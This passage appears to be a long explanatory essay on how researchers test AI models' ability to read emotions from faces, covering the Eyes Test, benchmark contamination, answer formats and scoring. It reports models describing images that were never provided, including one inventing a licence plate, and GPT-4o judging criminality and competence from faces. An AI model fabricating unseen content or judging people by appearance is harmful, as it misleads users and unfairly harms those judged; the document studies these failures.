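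Voting raises GPT-4o's score much less because its runs tend to repeat the same errors. If GPT-4o gives a distractor a probability of 80 percent, most runs will choose it, and adding more runs makes it more likely to win the vote. As the number of runs grows, the group's score therefore approaches the share of items on which GPT-4o's most probable answer is the target. Akben and colleagues put this share at 90 to 93 percent, hardly better than the score of a single run.

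The comparison is uneven because the answer key favours human crowds and the runs all come from a single model. Using a group of different models would be fairer, although models trained on similar data might still share many mistakes.

Akben and colleagues recommend relying on groups of people when accuracy is vital, as in clinical diagnosis or security screening, and warn that GPT-4o would misinterpret about 7 percent of emotional expressions. Caution in such settings is sensible, but the test doesn't support that figure. It measures how often GPT-4o's most frequent answer to an item differs from the answer key, and nobody knows how often the Eyes Test's key is wrong about what a face expresses.

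Mixed groups, with ten people for every GPT-4o run, did slightly better than people alone on the Multiracial Eyes Test, at 97.1 percent compared with 96.0. There was almost no room for improvement on the Eyes Test.

### How much does a face reveal about a feeling?

Felt emotion is what a person experiences, displayed emotion is what the face shows, and perceived emotion is what observers think they see. Correct answers based on observers' votes record perceived emotion, while those based on instructions to actors record the emotion the actors meant to display. Neither kind records felt emotion, which is probably what most people think of when they hear that an AI model can "read emotions".

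This wouldn't matter much if the three nearly always matched. According to basic emotion theory, the tradition Ekman founded, a small set of emotions each have a characteristic facial expression. The expression for fear, for example, involves a particular combination of seven muscle movements. If people reliably made this face when they felt afraid and rarely made it otherwise, anyone good at recognizing the expression would also be good at telling who was afraid.

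Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for this idea in *Emotional expressions reconsidered* and found it much weaker than many people assume. How people express anger, fear and other common emotions varies considerably across cultures, across situations, and even between people in the same situation. For example, angry people often don't scowl, and people often scowl for other reasons, such as concentration.

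A signal of emotion, such as a scowl, can fail in two ways. Someone may be angry without scowling, or may scowl for another reason. An answer key that labels every scowl "angry" doesn't account for either possibility.

*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) combined studies of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise to estimate how often each emotion occurs together with its predicted expression. In the studies that looked for the full predicted expression, coded muscle by muscle, the average co-occurrence was 0.13, where 1 would mean that the expression always accompanied the emotion.

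*Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* describes one of Fernández-Dols's own experiments, in which participants watched the scene from *The Shining* where Jack Nicholson, carrying an axe, comes after his wife as she hides in the bathroom. Of the 14 participants who reported feeling only disgust, one showed the predicted expression. None of the 11 who reported surprise did. Both of the people who reported fear did, but two people are too few to tell us much.

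A smile also doesn't reliably show that someone is happy. The same article mentions a study in which people smiled during both a frustrating task and a delightful one. Someone who saw only the smile would need context to tell which task the person was doing.

*More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express* re-examines the studies behind the common belief that a genuine smile can be recognised from the eyes. It finds none that clearly shows Duchenne smiles, which raise the cheeks and wrinkle the skin beside the eyes, to be signs of felt pleasure and nothing else. This matters for the Eyes Test because the skin around the eyes is nearly all that the test-taker sees.

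Researchers who think facial expressions reliably accompany emotions have good replies to their critics. In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) argue that Durán and Fernández-Dols misread their own results. Witkower and colleagues calculate that the link between emotion and expression is up to 1.5 times as strong as the average effect in social psychology, and stronger than 76 percent of the effects in earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology.

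Both sides can be right about the numbers. Imagine 2,000 people, of whom 100 feel disgusted. Suppose 13 percent of the disgusted people show the full disgust expression, and 1 percent of the others (a figure invented for this example) do too. The expression is then 13 times as common among disgusted people, which is a strong link. Yet 87 of the 100 disgusted people don't show it. Of the 32 people who do, 13 are disgusted and 19 are not.

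So the link between an expression and an emotion can be strong enough to matter for a theory of emotion but too weak for judging individuals. Being larger than most effects in social psychology is also a modest standard, because many of those effects are small. *Faking It Isn't Making It* similarly summarizes the research as showing that some expressions accompany certain emotions more often than chance, but that the relationship is weak and variable.

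Other defenders argue that the older studies examined too few of the ways people express emotion. Keltner and Cordaro, in *Debate*, accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression. They point out that people also express emotion through gaze, voice, touch and movements of the head and body, and that expressions unfold over time. This makes basic emotion theory more plausible, but it does little to support the Eyes Test, because a still photograph of a strip of face leaves out nearly all of these signals.

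Research with richer material finds more evidence that faces carry information about felt emotion. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* covers 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 emotional videos. The participants, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, also reported how the videos made them feel. Their reports varied along 21 dimensions, and facial movements predicted at least 12 of them. This is some of the best evidence available because the researchers compared faces with people's own reports instead of observers' guesses. The study also found very large differences between individuals in what they felt, so a pattern that holds across thousands of reactions may still be a poor guide to one person.

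Cowen and colleagues used machine learning to study facial expressions in videos of everyday life. They found that sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide (Bownds, 2020). This suggests that expressions are not arbitrary, but a match between a face and a situation does not measure what the person felt.

Faces seem to carry some information about feelings, and more when they move and when the viewer knows the situation. It is less clear how much the eyes alone reveal about the states in the Eyes Test. Most research on whether people make the expressions predicted for an emotion concerns the basic emotions, which Baron-Cohen and colleagues deliberately left out of the test. There is much less evidence that people who feel "preoccupied" or "tentative" make a recognisable face.

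In recital 44 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, EU lawmakers made largely the same criticisms as Barrett and colleagues. They cited serious concerns about the scientific basis of systems that infer emotions, noted that expressions vary across cultures and situations and even within one person, and listed "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" as key shortcomings.

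On this basis, the Act prohibits the use of AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as images of their faces, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025. Recital 18 distinguishes between displayed and felt emotion, much as psychologists do. Software that only detects a smile or a frown doesn't count as emotion recognition unless someone uses the result to infer what the person feels. A recital isn't scientific evidence, though, and the lawmakers were also concerned about privacy and unequal power.

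### When people agree and are wrong

Even strong agreement among people doesn't make a judgement true. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji tested whether models judge character from faces. People do this quickly and often agree about who looks competent or trustworthy, but research has found little or no truth in these judgements.

The main experiments used computer-generated faces, so answers could not be checked against a real person's character. Earlier researchers had collected ratings of many faces, worked out which features made a face look more competent or trustworthy, and created versions of the same face with more or less of those features. GPT-4o saw two versions at a time and had to choose one. Lehr and colleagues counted how often it chose the face that people would tend to rate higher.

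It did so in 88 percent of trials about competence and 73 percent of trials about trustworthiness, with 600 trials each and a chance rate of 50 percent. Like people, it was also more consistent when the faces differed more. For competence, its rate rose from 70 percent for the most similar pairs to 98 percent for the most different ones.

GPT-4o made much more serious judgements on the same basis. When asked which of two people was more likely to be a serial killer, be arrested for human trafficking or run a Ponzi scheme, it chose the less trustworthy-looking face 69 percent of the time. Given pairs of rhesus macaques that people had rated as nice or mean, it picked the nice-looking one as more trustworthy in 66 percent of trials.

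The competence trials are close in format to the Eyes Test. The model sees a face, chooses from a fixed set of answers, and scores a point when its choice agrees with people's. If someone presented the trials as a test of reading character, GPT-4o would score 88 percent even though the questions have no true answers.

It would also score higher than people, who Lehr and colleagues estimate would choose the expected face in about 63 percent of the same trials. They calculated this from ratings on a nine-point scale, because nobody had given people the same two-way choice, and they warn against treating it as a precise comparison. Still, the result resembles the one on the Eyes Test, where GPT-4o also agrees with the majority more often than a typical person does.

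The majority is more likely to be right about emotions than about character, because expressions are at least loosely connected to feelings, while facial features seem to have almost no connection to competence. But a model can match the majority equally well in both cases, so its score alone doesn't show whether the majority is right.

Newer models agree with people's character judgements even more. In the competence trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the expected face 89 percent of the time, GPT-5 94 percent and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 96 percent. Lehr and colleagues also asked which of two people to hire as a university president, whose startup to fund, and whom to trust with a retirement portfolio. GPT-4o recommended the more competent-looking person 75 percent of the time, and GPT-5, a more advanced model trained to reason before answering, did so 97 percent.

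## Could the model have seen the test, or answered without the picture?

GPT-4o picks the answer in the test's key more often than most people do, but that alone doesn't show that it got the answer from the face. Its training data may have contained test items, their answers or close copies of them, a problem machine-learning researchers call *contamination*. The model may also have worked out the answer from the four words offered as choices.

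### Four ways to be right without reading the face

A model could get item 32 of the Eyes Test right, where the target word is *serious*, by remembering the answer key. The 2001 paper prints the words for every item and marks the target. Each photograph has its own set of words, as *Evidence of assortative mating for theory of mind via facial expressions* notes, so a model that had memorised the key could recognise item 32 from the words alone. A researcher can check for this by leaving out the picture, or by keeping the words and showing someone else's eyes. If the model still picks the original target on most items, it isn't relying on the picture.

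A model could also have memorized the photograph. The pictures came from magazines, so the training data may include the whole portrait next to a caption describing the person's mood. Leaving out the picture doesn't detect this, because the model needs the picture to recall what it memorized. To check for it, researchers have to test the model on unpublished photographs.

The answer options can also contain clues. In item 32, *serious* is the correct answer and the only option that isn't a kind of distress (the others are *ashamed*, *bewildered* and *alarmed*), so someone could get it right by picking the odd one out.

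General knowledge can also help a model answer without seeing the eyes. People in magazine photographs probably look serious more often than ashamed, so a model that always chose the most common state might beat chance.

Running the test without pictures shows whether a model can use clues in the answer words or knowledge of which states are common, but not which of the two it used. Researchers can separate them by regrouping the words into new sets of four. A preference for a common state will remain when the word moves to a new set, but a clue that depends on contrast with the other three words will disappear.

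### How well do the published studies rule out contamination?

Strachan and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may have seen both the faces and the answer options of the Eyes Test in training, which could have inflated its score. The test has been online for about two decades, and they count more than 8,000 citations of it. *Sex and age differences in "theory of mind" across 57 countries* alone uses data from 312,739 people who took the English version.

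That is one reason they added the Multiracial Eyes Test. They argue that GPT-4o can't have seen it because the model's training data end in October 2023 and the test first appeared online in April 2024. But Kim and colleagues had posted a preprint in 2022, and April 2024 is only when the journal published the paper.

The items themselves were also on the web earlier. Kim and colleagues tested their candidate items on TestMyBrain.org, a public website where volunteers take psychological tests. *Assessing Bias in Original & Updated Reading the Mind in the Eyes*, a student paper that seems to date from 2019, prints sample pictures and covers 4,820 people who took a mixture of old items and new colour photographs on the same site. The new photographs were probably an early version of the multiracial test.

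The dates neither rule out contamination nor make it likely. TestMyBrain shows volunteers how their results compare with other people's, but that comparison doesn't reveal the answer key. The journal article by Kim and colleagues lists the options for every item but marks the right word only in bold, which plain-text copies usually lose. If the preprint used the same layout, a model trained on its text may have been given the options without the correct answers marked.

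The argument from dates does not work for newer models. In a mailing-list announcement, *Our New Open Multiracial Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (MRMET)*, Jeremy Wilmer points out that anyone can download the test materials and item-by-item data.

Kim and colleagues also took all their words from the old test. They combined the words into new sets, so a model couldn't just copy answers from the old key, but it might have learned which words tend to be right.

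The new sets also have a weakness, because the 37 items use only 17 groups of four words. According to Strachan and colleagues, the test has 17 target words, and each one always appears with the same three distractors. Each group therefore has only one right answer, so anyone who knows the 17 pairings can answer the whole test without looking at a face. For example, *amused*, *curious*, *disappointed* and *excited* appear together five times, with five different photographs and the same right answer each time.

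The repetition matters for the runs in which Akben and colleagues showed GPT-4o ten solved items before the test, because each solved item reveals the answer to every other item with the same words. Ten items chosen at random would reveal about 22 of the 37 answers on average, counting the ten themselves. GPT-4o scored 81 percent without examples. If it had used every revealed answer and scored 81 percent on the remaining items, its total would have been about 92 percent. It scored 85 percent, so it doesn't seem to have exploited the repetition much.

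The best evidence that GPT-4o wasn't answering from the words comes from the upside-down pictures. Strachan and colleagues kept the same words in the same order, so a model that relied on the words would have scored the same as it did with upright pictures. But GPT-4o's accuracy on the Eyes Test dropped by more than 50 percent, compared with about 15 percent for people. On the multiracial version, GPT-4o's accuracy fell below chance.

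GPT-4o's answers therefore depend heavily on the picture. But it could still be remembering the photographs, since a model that recognises a picture the right way up may not recognise it upside down. The result also doesn't show how many items GPT-4o could get right from the words alone, because upside-down eyes can mislead a model in a way that a missing picture can't.

Measuring how well a model can answer without the pictures requires running the test without them, and nobody appears to have published such a run for either Eyes Test. Neither Strachan and colleagues nor Akben and colleagues included one. Bard's chance-level scores in 2023 might be an accidental example, if the photographs failed to reach the model.

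Researchers who do run this control on the multiracial version should account for its repeated sets of answer words. If a model without pictures picks a word at random for each set and gives the same answer whenever that set returns, it will still average 9.25 right answers, but one guess can decide its answers to as many as five items. This raises the standard deviation from 2.6 to 4.6, so even a score of 18 could be luck.

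### The film test

Refoua and colleagues give three inconclusive reasons for thinking that Gemini 1.5 Pro had not seen the MASC, the film about a dinner party.

They point out that only licensed researchers can get the test, while Google says it trains its models on publicly available data or data it has permission to use. But licensed material can leak, and researchers have used the MASC since 2006. The original paper also prints sample questions with their answers, including the one about Sandra and Sweden. If someone posted more of the questions on an open website, those would be publicly available too.

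In separate conversations, Refoua and colleagues also asked Gemini to name the test or the source of the video, list the questions and give the answers, and it failed each time. However, they didn't show it the film again in those conversations. A model doesn't normally remember a video from one conversation to the next, so Gemini might have been unable to identify the source even if it had memorized the film. Models can also use information that they don't reproduce when asked. Asking Gemini to complete a question from its opening words would have been a better check, though still not a decisive one.

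Their remaining argument is that a model trained on the answers should score close to 45 out of 45, but Gemini scored between 36 and 40. This is evidence only against complete memorisation. The average student in the comparison group answered 74 percent of the questions correctly. A model that had memorised 20 answers and matched that average on the other 25 would score about 38.4, and Gemini's average was 38.5.

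Refoua and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that they can't entirely rule out prior exposure. Elsewhere, they say that Gemini "was not trained on this specific dataset", which they can't know.

They also didn't ask the questions without the film, which is a bigger gap. The MASC may need this control more than the Eyes Test, because its answer options reveal parts of the story. For example, an option about bringing Cliff back into the conversation suggests that someone has left him out. Each question also has one option that involves no mental state. A test-taker who always ruled that option out and guessed among the rest would average 15 right answers instead of 11.25.

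### What models can do without images on other tests

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran the missing control on six widely used benchmarks, none of which is a face test. They gave models the usual questions and instructions to look at the image, but left out the image without saying so. Models often answered anyway and described pictures that didn't exist. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro made up a Texas plate.

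The *mirage score* is a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. A model that gets 80 percent right with images and 60 percent without has a mirage score of 75 percent. The four models in the study averaged between 70 and 80 percent. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 percent, with the medical ones towards the top.

The paper reports enough detail to calculate the scores of three models on three of the benchmarks. Each cell shows accuracy without images, accuracy with images, and the mirage score in brackets.

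| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 44%, 62% (71%) | 45%, 64% (71%) | 32%, 69% (47%) |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 44%, 66% (67%) | 49%, 66% (75%) | 38%, 78% (49%) |
| MMMU-Pro (30 academic subjects) | 48%, 76% (63%) | 50%, 68% (73%) | 45%, 81% (55%) |

The results for MMMU-Pro are particularly awkward because its creators had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve.

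Gemini 3 Pro got 32 percent of MicroVQA questions right without images and gained another 37 points with them. This contradicts Asadi and colleagues' summary that, in every case, models got more right without images than they gained from having them.

The mirage score also isn't corrected for lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that scored 70 percent with the scans and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 71 percent, even though it had learned nothing from the text. On the Eyes Test, GPT-4o scored 89 percent without examples, so random guessing would give it a mirage score of 28 percent.

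The wording of the control prompt also affects scores. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks in the table when it was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. A control worded this way may therefore underestimate how well a model can answer from the text alone. Gemini 3 Pro did better when the prompt named the benchmark, possibly because some of the questions were in its training data. Mentioning "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" in a prompt could have the same effect.

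Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average.

These figures don't apply directly to face tests. A medical question can mention a patient's symptoms and history, and some diagnoses are much more common than others. The Eyes Test asks the same question about each of its 36 pictures, and the only other text is four answer choices. It also doesn't come with 100,000 practice items from which a model could learn its writers' habits. But it is short and famous, which makes it easier to memorise than most benchmarks.

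*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model asked about a missing image sometimes answers from the text alone, and sometimes forms an internal representation of an image and answers from that. The evidence comes from simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of two open models. When the image was present, the classifiers could often distinguish responses that closely matched what the model said without the image from responses to questions it wouldn't answer without one.

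Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two-way split as a hypothesis. If it is right, better wording of the answer options would solve only part of the problem. Either way, a model's description of narrowed eyes or a raised brow is poor evidence that it used the photograph, because models write equally convincing descriptions without one.

### A check with face photographs

The one published check on face photographs is more reassuring. The consultancy AIMultiple repeated its benchmark of 70 labelled photographs without the images, and eight of the 12 models scored within a point of chance. Seven of those eight gave the same answer all 70 times.

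Without the image, Claude Fable 5 refused to guess on all 70 questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on 68, and both scored zero. AIMultiple doesn't report the other two models' scores without the image, but they can't have been above about 30 percent, because every model gained at least 37 points from the image and none scored above 67 percent with it.

The result differs so much from the one in *Mirage* partly because the text gives almost no clue to the answer. Every question offers the same seven labels in random order, and each label is correct equally often, so a model that always answers "happy" gets exactly 10 of the 70 right. The check therefore shows that most current models need the face when the text doesn't help, but not whether they would need the picture on the Eyes Test, where the answer choices change from item to item.

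The photographs come from a public dataset, so the models may have seen them in training along with their labels. But on three of the photographs, no model gave the dataset's label in any of its five attempts. For one of these, labelled angry, 59 of the 60 answers were "sad". A model that had memorised the labels would have repeated these doubtful ones too, which suggests that the models didn't memorise them, or at least not all of them.

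Researchers could look for the same sign on the Eyes Test. On items 23 and 25, most of Higgins and colleagues' American sample chose a word other than the target, so a model that always chose the target on those items might have memorized the answer key.

### New questions about famous faces

Another way to avoid contamination is to write a new test. Márquez-Pedregal, Pantaleón-Menéndez and Delgado Ben Mohatar were among the researchers who wrote one for a 2026 study in *Royal Society Open Science*. According to Francisco de Vitoria University in Madrid, where the lead author studies, they chose eight images, three of them seventeenth-century portraits by Diego Velázquez and five of them photographs by Arnold Newman and Roger George Clark. Each had a question with two possible answers, such as trust or threat, regret or satisfaction, and revenge or forgiveness. For one image, the test-taker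 had to imagine that the person pictured had just witnessed a particular action and decide whether that person thought it was good or bad.

The researchers gave the test to 230 people aged 19 to 28 and to ChatGPT-4o, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral. The people largely agreed with each other, and their answers served as the standard. ChatGPT-4o, Grok and Gemini came close to the human pattern. Mistral partly matched it, and Claude differed most clearly on trust and threat.

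The questions were new, so models could not have memorised the answer key, but the pictures already existed and may have been in their training data. The photographs show Pablo Picasso, Dwight Eisenhower, Shimon Peres, the poet Robert Frost and the photographer Bill Brandt, and one of the paintings is of Saint Paul. A model that recognises Eisenhower can answer using other information about him from its training data. It could also draw on centuries of criticism of Velázquez's portraits. Photographs of unknown people would have reduced this risk.

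Eight questions are also very few. Coin flips would match the human majority on at least six of them about one time in seven, and the study tested five models, each of which could have reached that score by chance. The researchers call the method "a rigorous benchmark" in the abstract but preliminary in the university's account, and the second description seems more accurate.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

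A better experiment would use new photographs of people who aren't famous and keep the photographs offline until testing ended. Suppose it had 100 items made from 25 sets of four words, with each set used for four photographs so that each word was right once. A model that ignored the pictures and always gave the same answer to the same words would get exactly 25 items right, so clues in the words and knowledge of common mental states wouldn't raise its score. Each item would need its own conversation, so that the model couldn't rule out words it had already used.

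The models and a few hundred people would take these new items and the old Eyes Test. The human scores would show whether the new items were harder. If people dropped from 71 percent on the old test to 65 on the new one, and GPT-4o dropped from 89 to 83, the new items would just be a bit harder. If GPT-4o instead dropped to 65, the same score as people, its lead on the old test probably came from having seen that test before.

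Three more runs on the old test would help to explain such a drop:

- **No picture, with the prompt unchanged.** A score well above 25 percent would mean that the model gets answers from the words, through memory or clues. Researchers should count refusals separately, because refusing is the right response to a missing picture.
- **The same words with eyes from another item.** A model that kept choosing the old target would be ignoring the eyes.
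- **The same eyes and target with three new distractors.** If the model's score fell much more than people's, it had probably been recognising the set of words.

Asadi and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, deleting every question that any of the models gets right without the image. This works badly for a short test with four options per question. If three models guessed at random, 58 percent of the items would be answered correctly by at least one of them, so the Eyes Test would shrink from 36 items to about 15 by chance.

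The MASC would need a new film, which is expensive, but asking Gemini the existing 45 questions without the film would cost almost nothing. Running the test with only the sound and then only the pictures would also show how much of the score depends on faces.

Even the full experiment could miss a small effect of memorisation. With 36 items, a score of 89 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. If memorisation accounted for two or three of a model's right answers, the effect would be hard to detect.

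## How much does the format of the question decide the score?

The Eyes Test asks the test-taker to choose from four words, and using photographs that no model had seen would not change that. People match the answer key far more often when they choose from a list than when they name the emotion themselves. Format affects models too, and changing the prompt can raise the same model's score from chance to nearly the level at which experts agree with each other.

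### Choosing a word and finding one

In a *forced-choice* test, the test-taker picks a word from a list. In *free naming*, they see only the picture and come up with a word themselves. Cassels and Birch (2014), in *Comparisons of an Open-Ended vs. Forced-Choice 'Mind Reading' Task*, compare the two formats to recognising something and recalling it. Most people find it easier to spot a name on a list than to remember it unaided.

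One reason is that a list lets people rule out wrong answers. Someone who has no word for the look in item 32 may still be sure that the man isn't ashamed. Researchers often correct for guessing by subtracting the chance rate and rescaling: (score − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), where k is the number of options. With four options, a score of 71 percent becomes 61. But the formula is only right if people either know the answer or guess blindly. Someone who ruled out two words on every item and guessed between the other two would still score about 33 percent after the correction. In *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, a study of a community in Tanzania, free naming produced lower agreement than choosing from a list, even after this correction.

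The words also seem to affect how people see the face. Nook and colleagues (2015) found that pairing faces with labels such as "sad" helped people recognise emotions faster and with greater sensitivity. People with alexithymia, who have difficulty labelling their own emotions, struggled with faces alone but not when a label was added. So a list of words can hide a difficulty that an emotion test is supposed to detect.

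Betz, Hoemann and Barrett (2019), in *Words are a context for mental inference*, tested the effect of answer format on the Eyes Test. Some people chose from the usual four words, and others had to type their own. Those who were given the words chose the intended answer more often than the others typed it, and the same happened with still and animated emoji. *Words matter when inferring emotions* (2023), a German replication, reported a median odds ratio of 1.77 when related words also counted as correct. At that ratio, if half of all free answers matched the key, about 64 percent would match with a list.

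The replication found a much bigger effect on the Eyes Test. Its 64 participants, mostly students, first named the emotions in their own words, then saw the same pictures with answer options. Two coders used dictionaries to check whether each free answer was a synonym of the target word or at least related to it. The published comparison of picture sets implies that providing options raised the odds of a match on the Eyes Test by a factor of roughly 30 to 40. At a factor of 30, someone who gets 65 percent right with options would get about 6 percent right without them. For short clips of whole faces showing basic emotions, the factor was only about 2.

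Much of that gap may come from the scoring. The Eyes Test uses fine-grained words, and a person who sees the right emotion but describes it differently can be marked wrong. Dictionary scoring can also be too generous. The German word *fröhlich* counted as a synonym for both amusement and happiness, so one vague answer could match two different emoji, and people did better at a few emoji without the list. They may also have done better in the forced-choice round because they were seeing every picture for the second time.

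Cassels and Birch gave children the children's version of the Eyes Test and accepted any answer of the right general type (positive, negative, neutral or hostile), so exact wording didn't matter. Children aged 4 to 8 scored 49 percent with answer options and 29 percent without, which is only slightly above the 25 percent expected from naming one of the four types at random. In a second study, typically developing children aged 5 to 12 scored 64 percent with options and 44 percent without. The options therefore raised scores by about 20 points in both studies, even under a very lenient scoring rule.

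Cassels and Birch argue that free naming is also the better measure of emotion recognition. In the younger group, free-naming scores correlated with an empathy questionnaire at 0.29, compared with 0.09 for forced choice. This is weak evidence for abandoning forced choice, because only 53 children took one version and 65 the other, and with groups that small the two correlations could easily differ by that much by chance. The difference was statistically significant only after adjusting for the unreliability of the measures.

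In *Revealing Variations in Perception of Mental States from Dynamic Facial Expressions*, sixteen students watched 25 clips of faces and wrote down what each person was thinking or feeling, without a list of words to choose from. They showed little agreement on any single word.

### What forced choice can still show

Much of what psychologists believe about reading faces comes from forced-choice tests, in which people pick an emotion from a list. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2002 meta-analysis of 87 experiments, 83 of which used only this format. The psychologist James Russell argued in 1994 that the format's popularity had helped sustain the belief that particular expressions reliably signal particular emotions. A viewer who thinks a scowling man looks confused or hungry can't say so if the options are six basic emotions. When viewers use their own words, agreement is moderate for posed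 expressions and weak for spontaneous ones.

Defenders of forced choice can reply that it still requires people to tell faces apart. If the faces carried no usable information, people would score at chance, but the 22,000 people in the meta-analysis scored much higher. Likewise, a list of four words doesn't by itself explain GPT-4o's score of 89 percent, especially since turning the pictures upside down sharply lowers it.

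The wrong options determine how finely a model must distinguish between emotions. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* points out that it is often enough to notice how pleasant and how energetic an expression is. If the options are *happy*, *angry*, *sad* and *disgusted*, a model can choose *happy* just by detecting a smile. This works less well on the Eyes Test because its wrong options are close in emotional tone to the right one. A high score on the Eyes Test is therefore decent evidence that a model can choose among similar words, but not that it can produce the right word unprompted.

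Agreement also doesn't prove that people are thinking about anyone's mind. *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* notes that people report seeing emotions even in printed letters of the alphabet, and agree on them about as much as they do for faces. They may be judging how other people would label the picture.

### Do the words help models too?

No published study appears to have asked a model to name the emotions on the Eyes Test, the Multiracial Eyes Test or the MASC without giving it answer choices. GPT-4o wrote its answers as free text in the study by Strachan and colleagues, but it was given four words to choose from. The MASC would be the easiest test to start with, because it already has a procedure for scoring open answers.

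A list of options probably affects the score, because a model can split its probability among words with similar meanings. Suppose that, without options, a model gives "sad" a probability of 25 percent, "worried" 20, "anxious" 18 and "concerned" 15, with the rest spread over other words. At temperature 0 it answers "sad", even though the three words for worry total 53 percent. If the correct answer is "worried" and the test offers it as the only word of that kind, the model may well choose it. The list would then have turned a wrong answer into a right one without giving the model any more information about the face.

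The closest research on free naming uses general pictures rather than a human emotion recognition test. In *Customizing Visual Emotion Evaluation for MLLMs*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had nine models list the emotions a picture might evoke. Each model named between 7 and 13 emotions per picture on average, but only two or three of its suggestions were kept as labels after a vote across models. Wu and colleagues argue that a fixed answer key rejects many replies a person would find reasonable. They prefer to have models judge whether a statement about a picture is correct, and GPT-4o still did clearly worse than people on that task.

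The order of the options may also matter. In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues cite research on multiple-choice text benchmarks in which small changes of this kind moved models by up to eight places in a ranking. A model that answers 28 of the 36 items on the Eyes Test correctly in any order, and picks the first word on the other eight, could score anywhere from 28 to 36 depending on where the correct words are placed. Researchers can check for this by rotating the four words through every position, which takes 144 questions instead of 36. Nobody seems to have published such a check for the Eyes Test.

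### A benchmark on which models seemed to fail

Format can also make a model look worse than it is. The best-documented example is EmoNet-Face-HQ, the benchmark of 2,500 computer-generated portraits. *EmoNet-Face* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 40 categories, which include anger and surprise but also longing, sourness and intoxication. Four experts with psychology degrees, drawn from a larger pool hired through a freelancing website, rated each portrait on every category from 0 (absent) to 7 (as strong as possible).

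The benchmark scores agreement with *quadratic-weighted kappa*, which compares the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement one would expect by chance. It squares each difference, so being off by 4 counts sixteen times as much as being off by 1. The formula is:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

If one expert rates four portraits 0, 0, 0 and 6 for anger, and another rates them 0, 0, 2 and 4, the squared differences are 0, 0, 4 and 4, which average 2. The chance level comes from pairing each of the first expert's ratings with each of the second's. The 16 squared differences average 9.5, so kappa is 1 − 2/9.5, or 0.79. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a rater who gave every portrait the same number would score 0.

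A single invented rating can lower kappa a lot. If the second expert had given the first portrait a 5 instead of a 0, kappa would be 0.31 instead of 0.79.

The experts don't agree much with each other. The average kappa between two experts is 0.20 across all 40 categories, which is slight agreement by the usual rule of thumb, though Schuhmann and colleagues call it moderate. Agreement is highest on elation, amusement, anger, surprise and gratitude, where kappa averages 0.468.

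The benchmark's conclusion that models don't reliably beat guessing comes from averaging two very different groups of models. Across all 40 categories, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.17 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.16, better than two of the eight human raters in the same table. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about zero. It would be strange if GPT-4o, which does so well on the Eyes Test, could detect no emotion in a portrait made to show a strong one.

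### Asking for exactly 25 emotions

In October 2026, Hallmen and colleagues published a new measurement using the same portraits, expert ratings and kappa statistic, but they changed how they questioned the models and read their answers. They focused on the five categories on which experts agreed most, which they had chosen before scoring any model.

One of the original prompts required a list of exactly 25 emotions with ratings, excluding any rated 0. The software discarded lists of any other length and prompted the model again, up to 20 times. Experts marked an average of about eight emotions per portrait. A model that detected only three emotions had to add 22 others, and each added emotion counted against it if the experts had rated that emotion 0.

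Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested on the same benchmark portraits with two prompts, only one of which required a set number of emotions. With that prompt, it named 25 emotions for every portrait and scored −0.001 on the five categories. With the other, it named about five and scored 0.432, close to the agreement of 0.468 between two experts.

This shows that the prompt had a large effect, but not that the number 25 was the only problem. The second prompt also included worked examples and asked the model to justify each rating. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.000 with that same prompt while naming fewer than five emotions per portrait. When Hallmen and colleagues enforced the 25-emotion rule on one of their own models, Gemma-3-12b, it scored 0.491.

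Inventing ratings should make a model's answers noisier without removing all connection to the faces. A technical fault would also produce a score of almost exactly zero, for example if the pictures never reached the model or its answers were matched to the wrong portraits. There is no direct evidence of such a fault, but it would explain Claude's result better than the number of emotions does.

### Reading the probability of "yes"

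Hallmen and colleagues then tried asking a separate question for each category, such as whether the face expresses elation, and started the model's reply with "Answer:". They took the probability that the next word would be "yes" and divided it by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", instead of letting the model write the word. If "yes" had a probability of 6 percent and "no" 90 percent, the result would be about 0.06.

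Even a very low probability can show a difference between portraits that a written list does not. For one portrait, three of the four experts saw some elation, but Gemma-4-12B left it out of its written list. The model's probability of "yes" for elation was only 0.011, but that was higher than for 84 percent of the portraits.

To compare these probabilities with the experts' ratings, Hallmen and colleagues converted them to the 0–7 scale by rank. If experts gave 80 percent of portraits a 0 for anger, the 80 percent with the lowest probabilities also got a 0, and so on up the scale. They set the conversion on half of the portraits and applied it to the other half, so that no model was scored on ratings used to set its scale.

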